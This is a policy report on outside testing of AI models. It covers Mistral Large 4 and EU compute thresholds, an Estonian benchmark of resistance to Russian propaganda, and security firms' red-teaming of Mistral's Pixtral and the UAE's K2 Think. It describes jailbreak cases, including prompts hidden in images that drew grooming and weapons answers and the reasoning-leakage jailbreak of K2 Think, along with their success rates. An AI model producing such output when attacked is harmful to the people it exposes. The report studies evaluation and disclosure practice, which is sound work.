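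Whether Mistral Large 4 crosses the threshold of 10^25 operations is less clear. Mistral announced it on 6 October 2026 as its largest and most capable model, with a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. It would cross the threshold at about 34 trillion tokens, slightly fewer than Qwen3 used. Mistral trained the model on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, each of which can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. The cluster would reach the threshold in about a month if the chips ran at 40 percent of that speed, or two months at 20 percent.

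Mistral hasn't said how long the training took, and some of that time may have been spent on other work. But flagship models often train for months, so Large 4 may well be over the threshold. The estimate also leaves out the computation used to generate any synthetic data and to do most of the later training by trial and error, both of which the Act counts.

If Large 4 is a systemic-risk model, Mistral would have trouble using the exception for similarly safe models. Its earlier models couldn't serve as a reference because Large 4 is more capable than all of them, and a competitor's closed model couldn't because Mistral doesn't know enough about how it works. Mistral also reports that Large 4 scored 82 percent on a test of reproducing and then patching a real software vulnerability, higher than any other model. Several leading closed models score near zero on that test because they refuse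 the task. Mistral presents this as an advantage for defenders, and it may be one, but the Code's rules on cyber risk are meant to have outsiders examine this kind of ability.

### What is known about outside tests of Large 4

Mistral said that "cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners, and state authorities" were red-teaming a version with less moderation and more cyber capability before it released the weights. This version resembles the one with the fewest safeguards, which evaluators should get under the Code. But Mistral didn't name the testers, or say in its announcement whether they would publish anything. Some of the partners may be customers, which would make them second parties in ISO/IEC's terms.

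When Mistral announced that this red-teaming was under way, the public could already use a preview of Large 4. A public preview probably counts as placing a model on the market, and the Code requires the full assessment before then. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported that Mistral released the weights on 29 October, about 17 working days after the announcement. The Code suggests 20 working days for a typical evaluation. Mistral may have arranged earlier tests that it hasn't described, and if Large 4 is below the threshold, the Code required no outside evaluation.

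Most of the public outside evidence concerns capability. The independent testing company Artificial Analysis found weaknesses in Large 4's programming ability but supported Mistral's claims about cybersecurity, according to LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026). Orange Cyberdefense, the security arm of the French telecoms company Orange, plans to test the model in depth. The weights would already be available to download by then, so the tests could help customers decide how to use the model but couldn't stop its release.

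In an outside safety test, the industry consortium MLCommons rated an older model, Mistral Large 24.11, "Very Good" in French (MLCommons' *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)*). Its benchmark covers hazards such as hate, defamation and indiscriminate weapons. The test included a filter on the model's answers, so the rating doesn't apply when someone downloads the weights and runs the model without the filter.

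A search of Mistral's announcement of Large 4, its legal page for Large 3 and press coverage of the Large 4 release found neither a safety framework under the Code nor a report by a named outside evaluator. Mistral may have given such documents to the AI Office. Mistral could settle the most basic question by publishing the number of operations it used to train Large 4.

### Smaller labs and the American thresholds

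Most sovereign labs are far below the EU's threshold. Sarvam gives its 105-billion-parameter model, Sarvam-105B, 10.3 billion active parameters and says that it trained the model on 12 trillion tokens:

6 × (10.3 × 10^9) × (12 × 10^12) ≈ 7.4 × 10^23 operations

That is about 7 percent of 10^25. Even if the model used all 105 billion parameters for every token, the total would be 7.6 × 10^24, still under the threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a language model counts as general-purpose from about 10^23 operations, so Sarvam would have some duties if it offered the model in the EU, such as having a copyright policy. It wouldn't need an outside evaluator unless the Commission designated the model.

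The threshold may change. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10^25 within a few years, and they urge the Commission to raise the threshold, consider measures of capability or let developers contest the presumption faster. They argue that systemic risk, as the Act defines it, comes from capabilities at the frontier. On that view, a model like Large 4 could exceed today's threshold without warranting the strictest rules.

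The argument is weaker for open weights. A closed model slightly behind the frontier adds little danger if the same people can use better closed models. But those better models may refuse to attack a computer system, and their owners can block a user who keeps trying, while nobody can block a user who has downloaded Large 4.

American states also consider a developer's revenue. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's compute threshold. In California, these developers have to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but they don't have to use any. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large frontier developers to have independent audits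 every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require them.

Mistral would probably fall outside the Californian and New York rules. Asplund's title describes it as a $400 million-a-year company, and by the earlier estimate, its cluster would need ten months to perform 10^26 operations. Sarvam is far below both limits.

Brundage and colleagues worry that audits will impose costs small companies can't bear, and a revenue threshold protects those companies. It works less well for publicly funded labs. A university such as MBZUAI sells little, and a government can give a lab enormous computing power without adding to its sales. If the threshold is meant to identify who can afford an audit, it would make sense to count state support as well. Regulators also can't tell from a lab's revenue or compute whether a government has put a modest model in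 charge of fraud alerts.

### France's institute for AI evaluation

France has public evaluators of its own. In January 2025 the government set up INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, by bringing together four existing bodies:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science
- PEReN, a team of data scientists who help regulators examine digital platforms
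- LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing

Together they have most of the skills needed to evaluate Large 4. The institute's job is to analyse risks to national security, support the regulation of AI, and evaluate the performance and reliability of models.

INESIA is a partnership of these bodies rather than a new legal entity, and it has no power of its own to demand a model, a document or an interview from a developer. The AI Act reserves enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models for the Commission. INESIA can test whatever is openly available, but it needs the developer's agreement to test anything else. ANSSI could be one of the "state authorities" that tried Large 4 before Mistral released the weights, but Mistral hasn't named those authorities.

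The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security steers the institute together with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise. The directorate also promotes French industry, and the French army is a Mistral customer. An unfavourable report on Large 4 would therefore embarrass other parts of the state, which gives the government a reason to keep it private.

LNE has the longest record of outside assessment. Since 2021 it has offered certification of how companies design, develop, evaluate and maintain AI systems. This certification is closer to an audit in ISO/IEC's sense than a red-team exercise is, but it covers the company's process rather than the behaviour of any particular model.

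We found no published INESIA test of a French model, apart from joint exercises with institutes in other countries. INESIA wouldn't need new powers to run one, because its members have been able to download Large 4 since 29 October. They can try to remove its safeguards and measure how much it could help an attacker. They would still need Mistral's cooperation to see the training data and the company's own test results.

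## An Estonian public institute tests Mistral's models for Russian propaganda

In June 2026 the state-funded Institute of the Estonian Language compared how well 60 language models resist Russian propaganda. The best of the four Mistral models came 47th, according to the Financial Times' *Europe’s AI champion Mistral vulnerable to Russian disinformation, study finds*. INESIA doesn't seem to have published a test of Mistral's models.

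The institute needed only black-box access, so it could test the models without Mistral's cooperation. It chose the questions, the Estonian state paid, and the institute published the scores on its own leaderboard, *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, so Mistral had no say over the tester, the funding or the publication. The leaderboard has six benchmarks, mostly about Estonian language and knowledge, and a model's overall score is the simple average of its scores on the benchmarks it was tested on. Mistral's 47th place is its rank on the propaganda benchmark only.

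### How the benchmark works

The questions cover 14 narratives that the institute regards as Russian propaganda. One is that Russia has been rescuing Ukrainian children from war zones through legitimate evacuations. Others are that NATO broke a promise not to expand eastward after German reunification, and that Russians, Ukrainians and Belarusians are not separate peoples. Propastop, an Estonian blog that tracks disinformation, helped identify the narratives, according to BNN's *Pētījums* (2026), a Latvian summary of the research.

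The institute put 75 questions to the models in English, Russian and Estonian. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, some were neutral, some biased and some manipulative. For example, a neutral question about NATO might ask what Western leaders promised in 1990, and a biased one might ask why NATO broke its word. A manipulative one might request a speech that blames NATO for the war. The models had no web search or other tools, so they answered from what they had learned in training. Another language model then graded each answer from 1 (repeats the Russian claims) to 5 (balanced).

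### The scores

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 95.2, followed by its Claude Opus 4.7. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus came next. All four Mistral models scored below 40 percent, including Medium 3.5, its newest at the time. Desmarais reports in *New report raises concerns over Russian propaganda* that at least 12 of Mistral's answers referred to sanctioned sources such as Russia Today and Sputnik.

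Journalists disagree about what the 40 percent score covers. Desmarais applies it to all the areas tested, while the Financial Times links it to "malicious" propaganda, which may mean only the manipulative questions. BNN reports that the models' weaknesses appeared only when users asked loaded questions or looked for biased material. If the score covers only the manipulative questions, a civil servant who asks a Mistral model a neutral question may get a much better answer than the score suggests.

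The press reports also don't explain how the institute turned grades into percentages. If a grade of 1 counts as 0 percent and a 5 as 100 percent, a score of 40 percent means an average grade of 2.6, and Claude Fable 5's score means an average of 4.8. If the institute instead divided the average grade by five, 40 percent would mean an average of 2.

Arvi Tavast, the institute's director, told the Financial Times that commercial models appeared to be safer and more resistant than open-source ones. But many government and security organisations can't use commercial models because they would have to share confidential information. Nemotron 3, whose weights Nvidia publishes, ranked directly behind the leading Claude models, which suggests that these organisations don't have to accept a weak model. Estonian officials couldn't have used the winner, Claude Fable 5, when the results came out because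 it was unavailable outside the United States.

### A Claude model graded the answers

The judge was Claude Opus 4.5, and Claude models took the top places. A model judge may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own in wording or degree of caution. It may also share errors with closely related models. For example, if Claude Opus 4.5 is wrong about a fact of Soviet history, it will probably not mark Claude Opus 4.7 down for the same error.

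Vetto, a company that tests models for political neutrality, points out that judge models may have political biases too, and it uses a panel of four instead of one. In its test, Grok 4.3 came first with a 72 percent pass rate and Claude Opus 4.8 came second with 57 percent. The test measures whether a model stays neutral through a long conversation, so its results don't contradict the Estonian ranking.

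The institute calibrated its judge, and Propastop's experts validated it. This partly addresses the worry, because experts who read a sample of the answers can catch a judge that consistently scores one family of models too highly. How much it helps depends on how often the experts and the judge agreed, and the press reports give no figure. The most useful evidence would be separate agreement rates for Claude's answers and the other models' answers, from experts who didn't know which model wrote each answer. Propastop also helped choose the narratives, so its approval can't show whether people with other views of Russia would grade the answers the same way.

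But self-preference can't explain much of Mistral's low rank. Even if ten of the 60 models were Claudes and all ten finished ahead of Mistral, removing them would only move Mistral's best model to 37th out of 50. Bias could explain the rest only if the judge also favoured many other companies' models over Mistral's.

The institute could test for this by having models from two other developers regrade the same answers. If all 60 models answered 75 questions in three languages, there are 13,500 answers, which a language model can grade quickly. Outsiders would have to collect new answers first, because the institute's public files appear to contain the scores but not the answers.

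### How precise the scores are

Seventy-five questions is a small sample. If the questions were independent and each scored pass or fail, a score of 40 percent would have a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 75), or about 5.7 points. The 95 percent margin of error would be about 11 points either way, giving a range of 29 to 51 percent. If the 40 percent covers only the manipulative questions, and there were 25 of them, the margin would be about 19 points.

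Grades from 1 to 5 usually give a more precise result than pass-or-fail marks, which put every answer at one end of the scale and so spread the marks as widely as possible. If a model's grades had a standard deviation of one grade, or 25 points on a 0-to-100 scale, the margin of error on 75 questions would shrink from 11 points to about 6.

The questions aren't independent, however. There are only about five for each narrative, and a model that accepts a claim about NATO in one wording will probably accept it in another. The usual correction multiplies the variance by

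1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of questions per narrative and ρ is the correlation between answers on the same narrative. With m at 5.4 and ρ at 0.3, the variance is 2.3 times as large, and the 75 questions are worth only about 32 independent ones. The margin grows to about 17 points for pass-or-fail marks and 9 for grades. Translating the questions into three languages adds less information than tripling their number would, for the same reason.

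The gap of more than 55 points between Mistral and Claude Fable 5 is much larger than any of these margins. All the models faced the same questions, which makes comparisons somewhat more precise, but gaps between neighbours in the ranking may still fall within the margins. Mistral's 47th place might be indistinguishable from 42nd. The University of Basel handles this well on its own leaderboard by marking models whose differences fall within sampling error.

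### What changes with web search

Claude's lead may disappear when models can search the web. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) looked at topics that mainstream news outlets barely cover. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70 percent of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71 percent. A search on such topics may return little except the sites that invented the story. The narratives in the Estonian test are much better known, so the models' training data probably includes many rebuttals of them.

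The language of the question also affects the answer. Researchers at NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga asked four AI applications, including Claude, about Latvia's parliamentary elections in October. In Russian, 34.6 percent of the answers cited at least one source that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8 percent in English and 4 percent in Latvian, according to Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026). Citing such a source can be harmless if the answer explains what the source is. In the Estonian test, the cheaper and open models also did noticeably worse in Russian. A ministry that plans to connect a model to the web should test it with web access, in every language its users speak.

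### Safety property or political standard

Evidence can settle some of the 14 narratives, and a model that repeats a false one misleads people just as a wrong answer about a pension does. Others mix fact with judgement. No treaty ruled out NATO's expansion, but historians still argue about what Western officials' informal assurances to Soviet leaders in 1990 amounted to. An answer that explained both points might look balanced to one grader and too friendly to Russia to another. The Kyiv Independent criticises Western models for not naming the aggressor in the war, so Ukrainian graders might mark down a balanced answer that Estonian graders would score well.

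Some researchers do treat this as safety. EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026) has countering historical revisionism as one of its four criteria, and Claude models lead its preliminary ranking too. For governments near Russia it is also a matter of national security. Cook reports that Estonia's foreign intelligence service tested the Chinese model DeepSeek and warned that it "inserts Chinese propaganda into its answers" on the country's security. Cook also describes a study, funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, that criticises Chinese models including Alibaba's Qwen family. Qwen did well in the institute's test, so a model can apparently reject Russian propaganda and still repeat Chinese propaganda.

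An Estonian ministry is entitled to make resistance to Russian propaganda a condition of buying a model. That requirement is harder to defend as a safety standard for everyone, because any government could use the same method with its own list of hostile narratives. The benchmark would be more useful abroad if it had separate scores for claims that can be checked against documents.

Unlike France, Estonia has no stake in Mistral, so its institute can publish a bad result without embarrassing its own government. Estonia has contracts with OpenAI and Google for its schools, but these don't seem to have helped either company in the test. BNN reports that Google's Gemini models were inconsistent and that older OpenAI models scored poorly. Estonia probably worries more about Russian propaganda than most EU members, so a buyer in Portugal might reasonably give the result less weight.

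### Why MLCommons gave Mistral a better grade

MLCommons' "Very Good" rating for Mistral Large 24.11 in French and the Estonian result can both be right, because the two tests measure largely different things. MLCommons tests for 12 hazards, and propaganda isn't one of them. The closest is defamation, which covers false statements likely to injure a living person's reputation. That might include a made-up story about the Ukrainian president's finances, but not a false account of NATO's history.

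MLCommons also tested a 2024 model with a filter on its answers, while the institute tested models without Mistral's product filters. Such a filter might not have helped much in the Estonian test, because a filter designed to block instructions for making weapons is not meant to stop a politely worded paragraph about the Soviet Union.

The grades are also relative. "Very Good" means less than half as many bad answers as a reference system, which MLCommons based on the two best performers among open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The reference system did badly on some hazards, including indiscriminate weapons, where the published boundaries imply that about 30 percent of its answers broke the rules. Another system could break them nearly 15 percent of the time and still be "Very Good" on that hazard. MLCommons warns that a good result means only that the test found no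 critical weaknesses, not that the model is safe.

### Mistral's reply

Mistral told the Financial Times that the institute had examined its "raw models, before they are tuned and controlled by customers". It added that Vibe Work, its ready-made assistant, has filters to detect and block disputable sources. Trabucchi points out in *European AI and the propaganda test* that many users, and certainly many public systems, don't use Vibe Work. A source filter also can't catch a false claim that the model makes from memory without citing anything.

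Mistral's finished chatbot, Le Chat, had already done badly in another test. Blachez (2026), in *Mistral’s Le Chat, Europe’s Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods*, prompted it with false claims about the war in Iran that Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-aligned sources had spread. The chatbot repeated these claims 50 percent of the time in English and 56.6 percent in French. The French armed forces ministry said its version of Mistral's technology is a completely different, customised tool.

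In July, the British think tank Demos tested models from five developers, including Mistral, using 50 narratives from a fake human rights organisation founded by the leader of the Wagner mercenary group. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that all five developers' models cited the organisation favourably, and that Mistral Small 3.2 endorsed the organisation's claims about President Zelensky and cryptocurrency mining. Mistral again replied by distinguishing its raw models from Vibe Work.

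Outsiders can't tell why Mistral's models did so poorly in the Estonian test. NewsGuard, the American company that published the Le Chat results, suspects the Pravda network, hundreds of websites that seem designed to flood search engines and chatbots with Russian propaganda. The institute's test allowed no web search, so that material could have affected the answers only through training. Mistral discloses nothing about its training data, according to Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*. Trabucchi suggests a simpler cause, that developers of open models often leave restrictions to the customer.

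The press coverage of the benchmark mentions no buyer, investor or regulator that acted on it. When the results came out, Mistral was negotiating a €3 billion funding round at a €20 billion valuation. Regulators have little basis to act under the AI Act, since the Code of Practice covers manipulation only for systemic-risk models, and the institute has no powers over Mistral. The June scores don't cover Mistral Large 4, which came out later.

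## Tests by security firms of models from Mistral and the UAE

Like the Estonian institute that tested Mistral's models, some companies that sell AI security products test models without the developers' help. In May 2025, Boston-based Enkrypt AI reported that two Mistral models gave harmful answers to most of its prompts. In September 2025, Adversa AI defeated the safeguards of K2 Think, a model from MBZUAI and G42. Both developers have since released newer models, so neither result describes their current models.

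### Enkrypt AI's test of Pixtral

Pixtral is a family of Mistral models that read images as well as text. Enkrypt AI's *Multimodal Mistral Red Teaming Report* (2025) covers version 25.02 of Pixtral Large, accessed through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, and the smaller Pixtral 12B, accessed through Mistral's own platform.

Enkrypt AI wrote 500 prompts about the sexual exploitation of children and 200 about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It turned each prompt into a combination of image and text, because a filter that checks only the text can miss an instruction in the image. The models answered only in text. Human reviewers helped assess the answers, and Enkrypt AI calculated how often each model gave an unsafe answer.

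On average, 68 percent of the prompts succeeded. Enkrypt AI reports a rate of 90 percent for the weapons prompts. In one published example, both models produced descriptions of how an adult might groom a child, with a note that the information was meant for prevention. Enkrypt AI blacked out most of that text and published almost none of the other prompts and answers.

In the result that made headlines, Enkrypt AI found that the Pixtral models were 60 times as likely as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce material about child sexual exploitation.

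Mistral said that it had "a zero tolerance policy on child safety", that it was working with the child-protection charity Thorn on red teaming for this risk, and that it would study the results. *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation* (Davies, 2025) reports a different account from Thorn, which said it was in discussions with Mistral but wasn't working with it on any red teaming at the time. Mistral had earlier joined Thorn and other companies in a set of child-safety commitments and promised to publish reports on its progress.

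Enkrypt AI doesn't mention telling Mistral about the results before it published them.

### How firm the factor of 60 is

The factor of 60 depends on very few answers. If Pixtral Large failed on 68 percent of the 500 prompts, it failed 340 times, and a model that fails one-sixtieth as often would have failed five or six times. The ratio is 68 with five failures and 57 with six, so a single disputed answer changes it by about 11. Because of chance, a model that fails six times in 500 could easily have a true failure rate of anywhere from 2 to 13 in 500, which would put the ratio between about 26 and 170.

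The weapons figures are less consistent. Enkrypt AI gives a factor of 40 in its summary, "18 to 40" in its introduction and 18 for Pixtral Large in its results, and doesn't explain the difference. If the 90 percent applies to Pixtral Large, a factor of 18 means the comparison models failed on ten of the 200 prompts, and a factor of 40 means four or five. Enkrypt AI also calls Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet in some places, which is a different model about a year older.

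The 68 percent figure is more reliable, since correcting for chance or careless grading couldn't plausibly make it a good result. But Enkrypt AI designed the prompts to elicit harmful answers, so the figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary users would get one. It also doesn't measure how much the answers would help a criminal. A model's confident answer about a nerve agent can be wrong, and Enkrypt AI doesn't say whether a chemist checked the answers.

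### Two days from release to publication

MBZUAI and G42 (2025) launched K2 Think on 9 September 2025. Çıtak (2025) reported in *UAE’s new K2 Think AI model jailbroken hours after release* that Adversa AI's co-founder Alex Polyakov got past its safeguards within hours. Adversa AI published *AI Reasoning Leakage Vulnerability* on 11 September, which included prompts that had worked.

Adversa AI doesn't mention a fix or say whether it told the developers before publishing its post. Çıtak's article and SecurityWeek's *UAE’s K2 Think AI Jailbroken Through Its Own Transparency Features* don't cover these points or include a comment from MBZUAI or G42. The developers may have heard privately. If they didn't, anyone who read the post could try the same prompts on the public website before the developers had a chance to respond.

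Any fix would have been partial, because MBZUAI and G42 could change the hosted service but not the copies people had already downloaded.

The developers had tested the model's safety themselves. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *K2-Think*, took 100 cases from each of 23 public benchmarks and reported the share of safe responses:

| Area | Safe responses |
|---|---|
| Staying safe through a long conversation | 89% |
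| Refusing direct requests for harmful content | 83% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, or attempts to get round the safeguards | 72% |
| Cybersecurity and data protection | 56% |
| Average of the four | 75% |

In the developers' own tests, more than a quarter of the jailbreaks worked. The score for individual types of jailbreak ranged from 96 percent to 37 percent. Cheng and colleagues wrote that the model was weak against indirect attacks and that improving it was a priority. Their paper gave reason to expect Adversa AI's result.

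The paper also gives better information on how often the safeguards failed. Adversa AI showed examples on two subjects, car theft and malware, and gave no failure rate across a larger set of requests. The firm had no stake in the model's success, and its test added evidence that an outsider could defeat the live system in about an afternoon. The test was separate from the yearly external reviews that G42 promised in the UAE.

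### Later models and safeguards

MBZUAI released K2 Think V2 in January 2026. It has 70 billion parameters, up from 32 billion in the first version, and is built on the university's own base model instead of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) reports safety rates of 97 to 98 percent in three areas and 83 percent in a fourth, data and infrastructure, where MBZUAI rates the risk as "critical". The model refused 89.5 percent of requests to write software exploits.

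The four areas in the announcement don't include resistance to jailbreaks, so it has no figure directly comparable to the earlier 72 percent. MBZUAI also cites an independent evaluation by Artificial Analysis, but that measured general ability, hallucination and openness. MBZUAI doesn't mention Adversa AI's finding in the announcement.

Mistral has since released Large 3 and Large 4, and in 2026 it published the weights of Shieldstral, a model that checks prompts, answers and images for unsafe content. Given a yes-or-no question, such as whether an image promotes violence, Shieldstral returns a score for how likely the answer is to be yes. A filter that reads images could in principle catch the kind of prompt that Enkrypt AI used, but only for those who install it.

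A search of the companies' websites and the press found no public retest of either finding. The more recent outside tests of Mistral's models, such as the Estonian one, measured other things. It is therefore unknown whether Mistral's current models would do better on Enkrypt AI's prompts, or whether K2 Think V2 resists the attack that worked on its predecessor.

### What the testers gain

Both testers were third parties in ISO/IEC's sense, since neither made the model it tested nor planned to use it. But they still had an interest in the outcome. A company that sells protection against unsafe models has a reason to be harsh, because a report that finds nothing wrong brings in few customers. The auditors in Gujarat had a reason to be lenient, since they were paid by the plants they inspected.

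Enkrypt AI's report ends with a checklist for users of Pixtral that includes continuous red teaming, filters and monitoring. The company sells a platform that detects, removes and monitors risks. Adversa AI's post ends with an invitation to try its red-teaming product. Within three weeks, a third company, WitnessAI, was using the finding in its marketing. In *Closing the Loop*, its employees Ali and Ewais (2025) explained how its product would have stopped the attack.

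This interest can affect the choice of what to publish. Enkrypt AI said in its announcement, *Read the latest press release on the multimodal AI red teaming safety* (2025), that it had tested "several multimodal models" and that such risks could occur in any of them, but that the report focused on two popular ones from Mistral. "Several" may mean only the two Pixtral models and the two comparison models. If Enkrypt AI tested others, readers can't tell whether Mistral's were typical or the worst it tested.

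The comparison models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were closed models from two of the richest AI companies. A comparison with other open-weight models that read images would have shown whether Mistral was unusually careless or whether open models in general had weak safeguards. It would also have been far more useful to a government choosing an open model to run on its own servers.

The interest also affects how a company describes its findings. Polyakov told SecurityWeek that every Fortune 500 company using "explainable AI" in a regulated industry was "potentially vulnerable right now". According to the same article, Adversa AI doesn't suggest the attack will necessarily work on other models, and most mainstream chatbots lack the feature that made it possible.

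Security firms can fairly reply that they test models nobody else does. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, describes hundreds of public benchmarks for models' capabilities but almost nothing systematic for their safety, which developers mostly measure in private. Few public institutes would have examined K2 Think on the day it came out. The firms' tests also cost developers and taxpayers nothing.

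A biased tester can still be right. If Enkrypt AI shows that a model explained how to groom a child, the model gave that answer regardless of what the company plans to sell. The conflict of interest matters much more for claims about frequency and rank, like the factor of 60, because those depend on choices the reader can't see. The firms also fill the gap unevenly, because they gain most from testing models that are already in the news. They may never test a little-known model in a welfare office.

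### Making the results checkable

Adversa AI published its prompts, which lets anyone check its claim but also lets anyone misuse the prompts. Enkrypt AI withheld nearly all of its prompts, which was responsible given the subject but means readers have to take its word for the results. In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) released the code and data from their tests of models that read images, which used seven languages and four ways of presenting a prompt. Releasing this material is best for most subjects, but not for Enkrypt AI's 500 prompts about abusing children.

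Enkrypt AI could have made its report easier to check without releasing any dangerous prompts. It could have stated how many times each of the four models failed each test, whether any filters were on, what rules the reviewers followed, and how often two reviewers agreed when they didn't know which model had written an answer.

Enkrypt AI could also give the full set of prompts in confidence to a body with no product to sell, such as Thorn or a national AI institute, which could rerun them and publish only the totals. To prove that nobody had changed the prompts since the report, Enkrypt AI could include in it a cryptographic hash of the file, which is a short code that changes if even one letter of the file does. The same body could then test each new Mistral model with the same prompts, as long as Mistral had not obtained them.

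### What Mistral's terms prohibit

Attacking a model without permission may breach a contract. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports in *Use Restrictions* that Mistral's commercial terms prohibit security testing without its authorisation. But the clause it reproduces, from May 2026, prohibits the testing outright and doesn't mention authorisation. Mistral can still give permission separately, as it presumably did for the "vetted partners" who red-teamed Large 4. ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Commercial Terms* records revisions in August and September 2026, but the changes it describes don't concern testing.

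Mistral's own pages confirm that the ban applies to other customers. Mistral AI's *Terms of Service for consumers in the European Economic Area* (2026) prohibit bypassing moderation mechanisms and "performing any vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing". Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), which cover access through cloud companies such as Amazon, contain the same words. The terms prohibit testers from trying to get round the safeguards, but probably allow them to ask about NATO's history, as the Estonian institute did, because that doesn't bypass anything.

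Mistral can suspend the access of a tester who breaks this clause, and the limits on liability in the cloud terms don't apply to that customer. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) forbids any attempt to generate child sexual abuse material and says Mistral will close the account and report the matter to the police. Running Enkrypt AI's 500 prompts on Mistral's platform today could look like 500 such attempts. A version of the policy from May 2026 also forbids attempts to circumvent AI safety filters. ConductAtlas' *Security Violations and Circumvention Prohibition* finds no exception for research and says computer-crime laws in the United States and the EU might also apply.

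All of these documents are later than Enkrypt AI's test. The October 2024 version of Mistral AI's *Terms of service* for cloud customers used different wording, barring customers from using the models to "circumvent the intended features, functionality or limitations of the Model". It is unclear whether the test broke the terms in force at the time, and there is no public sign that Mistral took any action over it. Technology companies commonly ban security testing.

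Still, a security company with lawyers can tolerate this kind of uncertainty more easily than a doctoral student can. Researchers can avoid much of it by testing open-weight models. Mistral's usage policy doesn't cover its open models, so a researcher who downloads one and runs it on their own computer has to follow only its licence and the law. Testing the hosted products, which most people use, remains risky.

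The EU's Code of Practice protects some evaluators of systemic-risk models from retaliation. If Large 4 is a systemic-risk model, Mistral would need to exempt those evaluators from its blanket ban.

### Legal protection and coordinated disclosure

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, argue that AI should borrow from software security, where companies have long invited outsiders to report flaws. They make three proposals:

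- Testers would follow agreed rules of conduct and report flaws in a standard form, which would record details such as the version of the system and the policy that its behaviour violates.
- Developers would run programmes that accept reports on a broad range of flaws, and would promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith.
- A shared system would pass each report to everyone whose product might have the same flaw.

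The second proposal is a "safe harbour", like the one in the *Responsible disclosure policy* of HiddenLayer, another AI security company. HiddenLayer waives any of its terms that would interfere with good-faith testing of its systems and promises not to sue good-faith testers for getting round technical controls. A company can give up only its own claims, so Mistral couldn't promise that Amazon wouldn't close a tester's account or that a prosecutor wouldn't bring charges.

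One objection is that criminals would pose as researchers, and in Mistral's logs a tester's prompts about grooming look much like an abuser's. The rules of conduct are meant to help tell them apart. A developer could ask testers to register beforehand, use a particular account and report their findings within a set time, while treating everyone else as it does now. But a developer that knows which account belongs to a tester could give that account a safer model.

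Piao, Li and Woods, in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36 percent had no established policy for receiving reports of flaws. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), another paper from the same research, found that companies concentrate on technical flaws, while most publicly recorded incidents concern harmful content. A policy written for technical flaws might give Enkrypt AI nowhere to send a report about grooming, which is why Longpre and colleagues want disclosure programmes to be broad.

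In return for protection, testers would normally accept coordinated disclosure, which means telling the developer privately and allowing time for a fix before publishing. Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* commits the security firm to sending the developer a detailed report on the first day, although the firm keeps the right to change the timetable. The non-profit FAR.AI worked this way when OpenAI invited it to test GPT-5. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that FAR.AI got past all the real-time safeguards, OpenAI dealt with the flaw before release, and FAR.AI held back the details for a time. K2 Think's developers might have had the same chance to fix flaws before release if they had invited someone like Polyakov to test the model a month earlier.

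It's often unclear whom to tell about a flaw in a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks researchers who find a flaw in several companies' services to report it to each company separately. For Pixtral Large, that would mean telling at least Mistral and Amazon. For an open model like K2 Think, it would also mean telling everyone who had built a product on the downloaded weights, and nobody has a list of them.

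Open weights also complicate the waiting period, which gives the developer time to repair the hosted service but leaves people running their own copies exposed and unaware that they need an extra filter. One compromise would be to warn the public immediately that the safeguards can fail, but withhold the prompts that defeat them until the developer fixes the hosted service.

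## G42's promise of yearly external reviews in the UAE

When G42 launched its Frontier AI Safety Framework in February 2025, it said it would "engage in annual external reviews to ensure compliance". These reviewers would check whether G42 follows its own policy, which is different from testing a model. Seven months later, Adversa AI attacked K2 Think, a model G42 developed with one other organization, without being invited. G42's first progress report, from October 2025, doesn't name a reviewer.

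### What the framework requires

Under the framework, G42 tests its models for dangerous abilities and adds safeguards to any that have them. G42's *Frontier AI Safety Framework*, the company's own summary, lists help with biological weapons and automated cyberattacks as the two abilities that require stronger protection, with autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as possible later additions. In the October report, however, G42 lists autonomous decision-making alongside the first two, so a reviewer would first have to find out which list applies.

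There are two sets of safeguards, each with four levels.

| Level | Against misuse | Against theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards | None needed beyond the basics; G42 may release the weights |
| 2 | Live monitoring, prompt filters, detection of unusual behaviour | Access controls, red teaming, simulated attacks |
| 3 | Red teaming, adversarial testing, release in phases | Encryption, access only with several people's approval |
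| 4 | "Maximum safety protocols" | "Maximum security measures" |

The summary doesn't explain what "maximum" consists of, so nobody could check level 4 from it.

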